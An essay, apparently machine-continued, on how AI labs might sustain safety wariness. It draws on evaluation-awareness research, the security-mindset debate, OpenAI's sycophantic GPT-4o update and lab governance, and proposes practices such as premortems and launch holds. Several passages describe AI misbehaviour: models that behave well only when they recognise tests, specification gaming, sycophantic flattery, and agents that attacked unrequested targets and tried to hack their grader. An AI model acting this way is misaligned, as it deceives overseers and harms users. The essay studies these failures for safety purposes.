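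The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Some researchers have changed a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to think it was in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem did this in 2025, the size and direction of the change in safety-relevant behaviour varied between models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was in a test, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But when Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models, this had at most small effects on the answers.

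A model's written reasoning can also leave out things the model has recognised. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, but says it is likely that they were sometimes aware of it and did not say so.

Models' awareness of being tested has already affected at least one safety assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped write, concludes that safety testing before release has become harder, partly because more models can tell tests from real use.

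This could mislead an organization that bases its wariness on data. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real sessions, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 1%.

If the next version misbehaves just as often but recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.01%. To the testers, this will look like a tenfold improvement in safety, but only the model's ability to spot tests has improved. Testers who practised intelligent wariness would mistakenly worry less.

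This affects only misbehaviour that depends on whether the model thinks it is in a test. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction would probably make the same mistake in tests. For ordinary mistakes like this, incident reports and near misses should be as useful in an AI company as in an airline. Even when a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested, a company can learn from real use, provided it detects the harm.

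People with a security mindset would try not to rely on a model behaving the same in tests and in real use. They might restrict what it can do, so that even a badly behaved model causes little damage. But Arbital's first line of defence is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, and somebody has to establish that this is true of a particular model. Yudkowsky wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a factual statement about what a given training method can and cannot produce. He sketched an example in 2017 but added that it still relied too much on words about what people want to happen.

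For current models, the security mindset also lacks its usual support, a short and solid argument that the system will behave as intended. A cryptographer can give mathematical reasons to think a hash is hard to reverse. Nobody has a comparable argument that a large neural network has the aims its developers intended, so developers still have to rely heavily on tests.

### Is machine learning like computer security?

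Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, argued in 2023 that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. In his view, most fields are not like security, and few people find its habits of thought natural. He would expect many more people to have learned those habits if they were useful for a wide range of problems. Machine learning has also repeatedly surprised experts in both directions, and many people who had detailed reasons to expect neural networks to fail turned out to be wrong.

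Pope's strongest argument is that training usually has no adversary. Suppose a security product blocks 99% of new attacks. Attackers soon find out what gets through and use only that, so the product ends up blocking almost nothing. An alignment technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time doesn't lose its effectiveness this way, because no adversary is looking for the cases where it fails. Pope therefore considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

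He also thinks that perfect robustness is too much to ask. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that nobody has good values. What matters is whether a person tries to avoid such situations, and an AI could do the same. He adds that raising children is the only case we know of where people shape the values of a general intelligence, and that a parent who approached a child with a security mindset would be a terrible parent.

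One critic replied that the AI itself is the opponent Pope could not find. Training searches through a huge number of possible models for one that scores well, and although training itself doesn't plot against anyone, the model it finds may be intelligent enough to look for ways around its constraints. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that users who try to trick a released model are adversaries already. He wants methods that never create a hostile AI, and he points out that Yudkowsky wants this too but thinks it is much harder.

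The remaining disagreement is factual. Pope's critic thinks most combinations of training data and goals would produce a misaligned AI, so developers need a security mindset to choose one that won't. Pope thinks models trained on large amounts of human text tend to understand what people mean, and that this has already reduced specification gaming, where an AI satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose.

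Later evidence does not fully support his optimism on this point. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models still exploited loopholes, and slightly more often when they reasoned longer, though this varied a lot between models. The *International AI Safety Report* says that exploiting loopholes in evaluations has become more common. But a model that cheats on a task is not necessarily hostile to people, so these findings are only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's greater fear.

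Whether 99% is close to a solution depends on what happens in the other 1%. If developers use the technique in 50 separate training runs, the chance that at least one produces an AI with bad values is about 39%. That is acceptable if they can identify and delete any such AI. But if the AI behaves well whenever it recognises a test, they may release it to millions of people. Pope's comparison with parents has the same weakness because an AI, unlike a child, can be copied millions of times before anyone discovers its bad values.

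Part of the dispute is only about what "security mindset" means. Pope criticises the claim that intuitions from computer security predict how hard alignment will be. Another reader pointed out that Schneier made no such claim and was describing a habit of asking how things can fail, which works on ant farms as well as on software. A commenter on the Arbital page made a similar distinction within Yudkowsky's position, between the easily defended assumption that a system told to maximise something may do so far too well and the much more speculative one that any impressive result of training may be a malicious superintelligence.

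This distinction is useful to an AI company. Its staff can ask how a safety measure might fail without first agreeing on how likely disaster is, but they need more evidence to conclude that most such measures will fail.

### Remembered threats and forgotten false alarms

The pseudonymous writer lc, in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, makes a different objection, about how security people judge each other. Colleagues remember a warning if the attack happens, but forget it within a few years if it doesn't. Someone who says that a threat is unimportant gets little credit for being right. Security people therefore have an incentive to list everything that could go wrong and wait for some of it to happen.

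Suppose a researcher warns of 100 threats and five of them happen. Colleagues who remember only those five will think the researcher has a perfect record, even though 95% of the warnings were false. A second researcher who warned of six threats and was right about three might seem less impressive, but would be far more useful to a company that can defend against only a few.

According to lc, money and self-selection make this worse. Frightening predictions raise the demand for security researchers, and people who choose the profession tend to believe the danger is large. Inexperienced hackers also underestimate defenders, so they keep inventing attacks that almost work. In a similar mistake that chess players call "seeing ghosts", someone who can't fully analyse a position defends against imaginary threats.

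As a remedy, lc recommends withholding credit for a proposed attack until someone demonstrates it. The essay gives the example of an imaginary conversation about fingerd, a network program from the 1980s. In one version, a guest at a party tells the program's developer that long messages might overwrite its memory. They agree on a defence by argument alone, but it protects against an attack that normally can't happen. In the other version, the developer demands a demonstration. The guest spends eight weeks building one, finds that the original idea was wrong, and proposes a defence that fits the real weakness.

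Even the second defence fails later, against a cleverer attack. Coral would have advised the deeper solution, which would have been to change the programming language or its compiler so that this kind of memory error could not occur. So lc is criticizing people who speculate without understanding the system in enough detail, not rejecting the security mindset.

The obvious reply is that nobody should build a hostile superintelligence to prove that it is possible. A later reviewer of the essay agreed, but suggested that people who have arguments and no demonstration should at least admit that they are unsure. Researchers can also build smaller demonstrations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could then adjust its internal activity to make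 it behave during a test as it did with real users. This gave them a known fault to test a remedy on, but it does not measure how often such faults arise when nobody trains them in.

Security people could test how biased their memory is by recording their warnings as they make them, then counting how many were not followed by an incident. Advocates of chronic unease need to do the same, because many of their best-known cases are disasters after which someone found warnings that had been ignored.

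### When it makes sense to tolerate some losses

Businesses tolerate a lot of insecurity, and they may be right to. A commenter on Yudkowsky's second dialogue, who had worked for a company that helped others prevent fraud, said that even large, successful firms were often bad at preventing it. Fraud made up a tiny part of their costs each year. Losses a hundred times larger would have ruined them but seemed unlikely, so they bought moderate protection and ignored most of what security experts wanted.

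Another commenter mentioned PayPal, which had not expected to deal with fraud when it started but succeeded largely because it learned to fight it. This is a good counterexample to Coral's view that a company without a security mindset at the start is doomed. A third commenter described a medical equipment company that promoted an ordinary manager to head of security, paid for training, consultants and conferences, and after some years had someone who could judge and hire real experts. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that an organization can learn the skill if it has time.

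One reader replied that many small holes are a reason to doubt one's estimate of the largest possible loss. Coral agrees with the businesses up to a point. She says fixing bugs as they appear isn't the wrong decision if the product handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone. She asks Amber whether each day's possible losses are small enough for the company to reimburse every customer, and whether staff would notice a problem within a day. PayPal could learn from fraud because no single theft destroyed it and the missing money was easy to notice.

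People who disagree about AI often disagree about whether its first serious failures will be small, visible and reversible. If they are, developers can learn from them, and Reason's methods will work well. If an early failure could be irreversible, or could stay hidden until it was large, developers need to get the design right beforehand. Nobody can settle this factual question just by counting the failures so far, because we would expect to see a long series of small losses first in either case.

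People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much to spend on protection, because that is partly a question of values. The commenter on the Arbital page who thought Yudkowsky's assumptions speculative also pointed out that a safety method can fail by being too expensive. If it makes an AI system 100 times as costly to run, developers are unlikely to use it, however elegant the argument for it. The commenter preferred to find practical methods first and then apply the security mindset to them, as might have been sensible in the early days of cryptography.

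A developer could follow this advice for most of its work and keep the stricter standard for failures it could not recover from. It would have to decide in advance which failures those are. Coral warns that deciding this also takes some security mindset, because software that quietly corrupts a company's data can look harmless for a month.

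## How wary are frontier AI developers, as far as outsiders can tell?

Outsiders see a developer's products and published documents, but they rarely learn which failures it thinks it could not recover from, or whether it would give up a launch to avoid one. Wariness matters most in private meetings where one person wants to launch and another has doubts. Five kinds of evidence would help to show what happens in those meetings.

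| Evidence | What would suggest wariness | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions made under doubt | Delaying or limiting a model that nobody has proved dangerous | Companies choose which delays to announce |
| Treatment of weak signals | Following up vague concerns before any harm occurs | Outsiders mostly hear about concerns that turned out to be right |
| Spending | Giving safety teams staff and computing power that product teams also want | Work on safety often improves the product too |
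| Staff testimony | Staff who say that managers welcome bad news | People who speak out may not be typical |
| Outside inspection | Giving critics access and letting them publish what they find | Inspectors see only part of a company |

Most large developers also publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. A framework alone is weak evidence of wariness, because the company writes it, usually judges its own compliance and can change it later. California law now requires large developers to publish one, so even a careless company will have one.

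Suppose a developer seems equally likely to be wary or complacent. If 90% of wary developers and 80% of complacent ones publish a safety framework, seeing one raises the chance that the developer is wary from 50% to only 53%. If 50% of wary developers but only 5% of complacent ones would delay a launch over an unproven worry, seeing such a delay raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

A long list of risks in a prospectus is weak evidence that a company is wary. Investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, so complacent companies list many risks too. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public ran to 335 pages, roughly 100 of them about risks, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026).

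### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI has described in unusual detail one decision it made amid doubts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to a shorter OpenAI explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

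The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

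Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Someone who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong with either. Similarly, the Mars Polar Lander's legs and software each worked as specified, but together they caused it to crash.

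Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which people at OpenAI call "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, whereas this model caused trouble by giving ordinary users what they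 liked.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people often enjoy flattery and a sycophantic model would probably have done well in it too. The testers' unease was vague, but it was one of the few results that would probably have been different if the model had been fine. Like the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, the testers were worried but could not prove there was a danger.

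OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of updates that felt slightly off to testers and turned out fine, so outsiders may judge it too harshly. If testers have such doubts about eight updates in ten, and one of those eight is bad, blocking all eight would delay seven harmless updates. Still, delaying a personality change by a week would have done little harm, and OpenAI could have used the week to find out what was bothering the testers.

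OpenAI was much better at correcting the mistake than at anticipating it. Staff monitored use of the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its full account on 2 May. Willison (2025), a programmer who had criticised the first explanation as "relatively thin", compared this one to a good postmortem after a service outage.

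The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B test looked good.

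This last promise addresses the actual mistake. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept it, because they may never hear about an update that the company blocked.

### When developers hold back

Developers sometimes delay a model out of caution. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI lost little by waiting, since GPT-2 was a research project and not a product.

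Anthropic reported a more serious delay in 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes chief executive Dario Amodei's disclosure on 30 November that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei said the company was not reacting to a security incident or to a credible concern about one. He also wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half of its lead.

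Anthropic has also paused some launches. It plans to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a small first step.

A complacent company would be unlikely to delay training by six weeks when no incident had forced it to. However, the evidence comes from Amodei, who revealed the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an essay that also argued for new laws. Outsiders can't tell whether the training would otherwise have started on time.

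Outsiders may also wonder who benefits from caution. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slower AI development in September. If all companies slow down together, the leader stays ahead. But this objection applies better to the industry-wide proposal than to the six-week delay, which Anthropic took alone while its rivals could continue.

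### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the policy by dropping that commitment.

The reasoning was that a company pausing alone would fall behind other developers without reducing the overall risk by much. *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, a newsletter from the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

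Both arguments have some force. If five companies are equally dangerous and one stops, at most a fifth of the danger disappears, and probably less, because its customers and staff will move to the others. But if all five reason this way, none of them will stop.

A promise to pause also protects a company from its own later judgment, because people who make it in a calm year can restrain colleagues who later have a rival's launch to worry about. NASA had a similar rule, which required serious anomalies to be resolved before the next flight, but it stopped helping when managers no longer applied it to the foam. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but people at Anthropic would have to reach that conclusion while they were under the most pressure to avoid it.

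The commitment Anthropic dropped in February suggests less wariness, and its later delay suggests more. The delay should count for more in judging how wary the company is now, because it was costly. The dropped commitment may be a better guide to how the company will behave under greater pressure.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than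 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signers include safety researchers, but also accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the statement directly, but Amodei addressed the same criticisms over the next two weeks. On the first day of trading, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

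Amodei gave a longer answer in his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", by which he means trying to show that responsible practices are possible and to make other companies copy them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits join because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He admits a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

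The statement's thousand signatures are weak evidence about what happens inside Anthropic, since few of the signers can have seen its decisions. The statement is right that the company weakened its pledges, but its main charge, that Anthropic is building the thing it warns about, doesn't show a lack of wariness. People who run a nuclear plant carefully also create the hazard they are careful about. The charge is mainly about whether anyone should be doing this work yet, and the company could be very wary and still be wrong to do it.

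A different criticism is more relevant to chronic unease. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A chronically uneasy person would also ask what happens if choices that seem right at the time turn out to be wrong.

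Amodei's response to a rival's accident was closer to that attitude. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to them, because more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

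Amodei was asking the industry to see this near miss as a disaster that almost happened. In experiments by Tinsley and her colleagues, seeing near misses that way made people more careful. As a precaution, his company also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and it has since begun working with some.

### What staff say

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get enough. That detail is more informative than a general complaint because safety researchers and product teams compete for computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company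 had a lot more to do. Leike's statement is now more than two years old and concerns only one company.

On 9 September 2026, AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who feared that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

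Two dozen people are a tiny share of the staff at these companies; Anthropic alone employs 5,300. Those who resign or talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues. An anonymous survey of all staff would be better evidence, especially if it included a question about what happened after they last raised a concern.

Employees may voice worries because their company hires people who take danger seriously and lets them say so, or because they have seen something dangerous that their managers are ignoring. A complacent company would probably have fewer worried employees, so these reports are some evidence against complacency among staff, but also some evidence that staff do not trust the company's decisions.

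The leaders of AI developers talk about catastrophe constantly, and so do many of their employees. In this they differ from the operators at Chernobyl, who had never learned to be afraid. If the developers have a problem, it is more likely to be the one at Barings, where managers knew what was wrong but always had something more urgent to do.

### What outside reviewers find

In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored AI agents inside the company. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring, and it deserves some credit for letting critics examine it.

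The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, grades AI companies from a greater distance. Its AI safety index, published about twice a year, covers subjects such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got an A in any of the six subjects, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI did best on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers.

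The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement against Anthropic. The ranking and the statement are consistent, because the best of nine companies can still be unsafe.

The index probably reflects what companies disclose as well as how wary they are, because the graders rely on public data and information from the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If cultures are as hard to change as Hofstede found, neither company is likely to have become much warier or more complacent since the previous edition. New documents or products could change a grade much faster.

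Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that let others download and modify their models. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That approach may explain part of a low grade for safeguards, but Mistral could still test its models for dangerous capabilities before release.

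### How labs differ from nuclear plants and aircraft carriers

Air traffic controllers had decades to get to know their equipment, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, used evidence only up to 8 November, so it missed new models from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff may have only just learned a model's weaknesses when its replacement arrives with different ones. The old model's good record is then weak evidence about the new model, especially if the new model can do things the old one could not.

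The worst outcomes also have no precedent. Nuclear operators can study Chernobyl, and aircraft carrier crews can study past fires and crashes, but there is no past case of people permanently losing control of an AI. This makes the danger easy to dismiss and the worry hard to resolve. An inspection can settle a worry about a corroded pipe, but no test yet shows that a very capable model will never act against its developers.

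Because they face competition, AI developers give up more by being cautious than an aircraft carrier does in peacetime. A nuclear plant that shuts for an inspection loses money but seldom loses its place in the industry. Altman told an audience in November 2026 that AI companies were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war", which he called a bad thing. A company that can't see how close its rivals are to a launch may assume they are very close and take risks to launch first, even if no rival is planning a launch.

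A delay may also cost staff their own money. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average. The typical employee probably has much less, since the total may include the seven co-founders, who have more than $20 billion each. Even so, someone with $10 million in shares would lose $200,000 if news of a delay lowered the share price by 2%, which is more than anyone at NASA stood to lose by asking for pictures of the shuttle's wing.

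Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to resist this pressure and can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But all seven founders, acting with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could therefore ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

In other ways, AI developers have it easier, because they get much more experience of small failures. A company that handles a million sessions a day will see 90 million in the three months after it releases a model. By the 3/*n* rule, if none of them caused a particular kind of harm, the rate of that harm is probably below about 1 in 30 million sessions. A nuclear plant could never collect so much evidence so quickly. But the calculation only works for harms the company would notice, and it is little help in judging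 a danger that depends on rare circumstances or on what a future model can do.

Developers can also run copies of the same model through a thousand simulated emergencies, whereas nuclear engineers can't keep melting down real reactors to see what goes wrong. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. This is one reason he wants more time now, although he thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The experiments are less informative if the model recognises them as tests.

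Finally, developers can often undo a mistake, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. This also helps with wariness, because people may admit a mistake more readily if they can still fix it. But it can also tempt a company to launch first and find the problems afterwards. That may be reasonable for a chatbot's personality, but no company can recall a model once thieves have copied its weights. Anthropic said such theft was one of the things it was trying to prevent during its six-week delay.

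## How could an AI lab keep its wariness alive?

Since a lab can't undo every mistake, its staff have to be wary before a launch, while everything still looks fine. Urging them to stay alert probably won't help much, since it didn't help the people watching Mackworth's clock. The lab would do better to find out why they are relaxing, because each cause needs a different remedy. They may be reassured by good test results, afraid to speak up, unable to read all their alarms, or too new to have seen the last accident.

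### When every result looks good

Before a release, the team can imagine that six months have passed and the release was a disaster. Everyone spends ten minutes writing down how it happened, and then they compare notes. The psychologist Gary Klein devised this exercise and called it a premortem. Everyone has to assume that something went wrong, so those who want to launch can't just say that nothing will, as they could in an ordinary review. People with doubts can also describe them without seeming disloyal.

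Klein helped to make the exercise popular in 2007 with a figure that the experiment he cited doesn't support. He wrote that, according to a 1989 experiment, imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. In that experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Moving it into the past made little difference. People gave longer explanations with more specific incidents when the event was certain, but the researchers did not test whether those explanations were correct.

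The experiment still suggests that "The release failed. Why?" should produce more detail than "How might the release fail?", and that the imaginary date probably doesn't matter. In a later study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people who did a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who used other methods, such as listing pros and cons, but this is an improvement only if they had been too confident to begin with.

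The exercise is most likely to fail by producing a long list that nobody uses. If ten people each write five stories, the team has fifty. It could pick three that its existing tests would miss and give each an owner and a test to run before launch. Before OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, somebody might have written that users loved the new model because it flattered them, and a colleague might have noticed that no launch test would catch this.

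The team also needs a rule for doubts that nobody can prove. NASA's managers made their engineers prove the danger, but a lab can instead require developers to show that a model's risks are acceptable before release. As written, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does this. Developers who sign it must decide beforehand what level of risk is acceptable. Before putting a model on the market, they must identify and analyse its risks and determine whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developers must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

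Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network is safe, so a lab that demanded strict proof would never release one. It can demand a written safety argument that lists its assumptions, and it can decide before testing which results would stop the launch. Suppose a lab runs 20 tests, and a good model has a 5% chance of failing each one by bad luck. The chance that it fails at least one is 64%. If a single failure stops the launch, staff will soon get used to explaining failures away. If the rule is to repeat any failed test and stop after a second failure, bad luck will stop only about 5% of good models, while a real fault will usually show up again. The lab has to adopt this rule before it sees the results, because afterwards people will be tempted to keep repeating the test until the model passes.

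### When people keep their doubts to themselves

People in a premortem only pretend that the release failed, and the psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found that pretended doubt is a poor substitute for real doubt. In one of her experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

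Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in such a comparison the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. The paper's own study varied whether the group knew what the advocate really believed, and measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions. Sincere dissent produced better results than every kind of devil's advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere challenger frees other people to disagree even if the challenger is wrong.

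These experiments measured how people think, not whether they make safer decisions, and the participants had no launch at stake. But the results suggest that appointing a devil's advocate could make a lab more confident, because its staff would have heard the objections and thought of answers to them.

A lab should therefore look for people who really have doubts. Before the release meeting, everyone who has worked with the model could privately write down the chance that the company will have to withdraw it within a month. The chair would then ask the person with the highest number to speak first. If nobody's number is above 2%, the lab could invite an outside critic who sincerely expects trouble. AI companies have many such critics. The main danger is that colleagues will dismiss one person as the house pessimist and stop listening. If the lab keeps everyone's estimates and scores them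 later, it can learn whether the pessimist deserves more attention or less.

People with doubts also need some power to act on them. At Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord that calls a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. A lab could give every tester a similar right to hold a launch for three days without having to prove there is a problem. After that, the hold would lapse unless someone had found a reason to extend it. A senior manager could overrule the tester, but only in writing and under their own name.

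Delaying a launch is usually as safe as calling off a landing on an aircraft carrier, because users keep the old model while they wait. But delaying an update that closes a security hole leaves people exposed, and stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's files could lose some of them. Engineers should design a safe way to stop in such cases before they arise.

The most likely failure is that nobody uses the right to hold a launch. Suppose a lab makes 40 launches a year, and at each one there is a 20% chance that somebody has serious doubts. If people acted on those doubts, the chance of a year without a single hold would be about 1 in 7,500. Managers who see no holds all year should therefore suspect that staff are afraid to use them, rather than assume that all 40 launches were perfect.

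A lab also needs a reporting scheme for doubts that come up between launches. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason lists five features of successful schemes in aviation. They protect people who file reports from discipline as far as practicable, keep their names confidential, and separate those who collect the reports from those who can punish. They also give quick, useful feedback and make reporting easy. Two people who managed such schemes warned that disciplining a single person over a report could stop reports from coming in.

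British Airways also scanned its aircraft's flight recorders for events outside safe limits, so it could learn of problems even if nobody was willing to report them. Technical managers discussed the serious events every month with representatives of the pilots' union. If someone had to talk to the crew, the union representative did it without telling managers who the pilots were. A lab could similarly scan the logs of its internal AI agents. If it found that someone had switched off a monitor, a colleague whom staff trust could ask why. Managers need to know if the monitor makes the work impossible, but a frightened employee would not tell them.

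### When there are too many alarms

All these practices give people more to read. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in about eleven minutes before an explosion. Guidance for process plants now treats roughly one alarm every ten minutes as manageable during normal operation.

A lab could limit how many alarms each reviewer handles in a day. The detector from the earlier calculation produces about 1,000 alarms a day, and each takes five minutes to review. If the limit is 50 per reviewer, or about four hours of reading, a team of 12 can review 600 alarms, and 400 go unread. Without a limit, each reviewer would have to handle 83 alarms, which takes seven hours without a break. They would start to skim, and the records would still show that someone had reviewed every alarm. With the limit, a manager can see the shortage and has to hire people, improve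 the detector or accept the risk under their own name. A manager could also hide the shortage by making the detector less sensitive, so the lab should record every change to the detector's settings and the reason for it.

A lab could rotate reviewers to other work every half-hour or so, since Mackworth's watchers recovered after a half-hour break. Over months, it could also move people between areas where problems are rare and areas where they are common, because wary nurses were more exhausted on units where little went wrong. Nobody seems to have tested the second kind of rotation, and one drawback is that newcomers don't know what is normal. They need a handover in which the person leaving tells them what to look out for.

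A lab should remove some alarms entirely. Boston Medical Center reduced the audible alarms on a cardiac unit by 89%, mainly by silencing minor warnings and upgrading the ones that nurses had to act on. This was a before-and-after comparison on one unit, but the size of the drop shows that many of the alarms were unnecessary.

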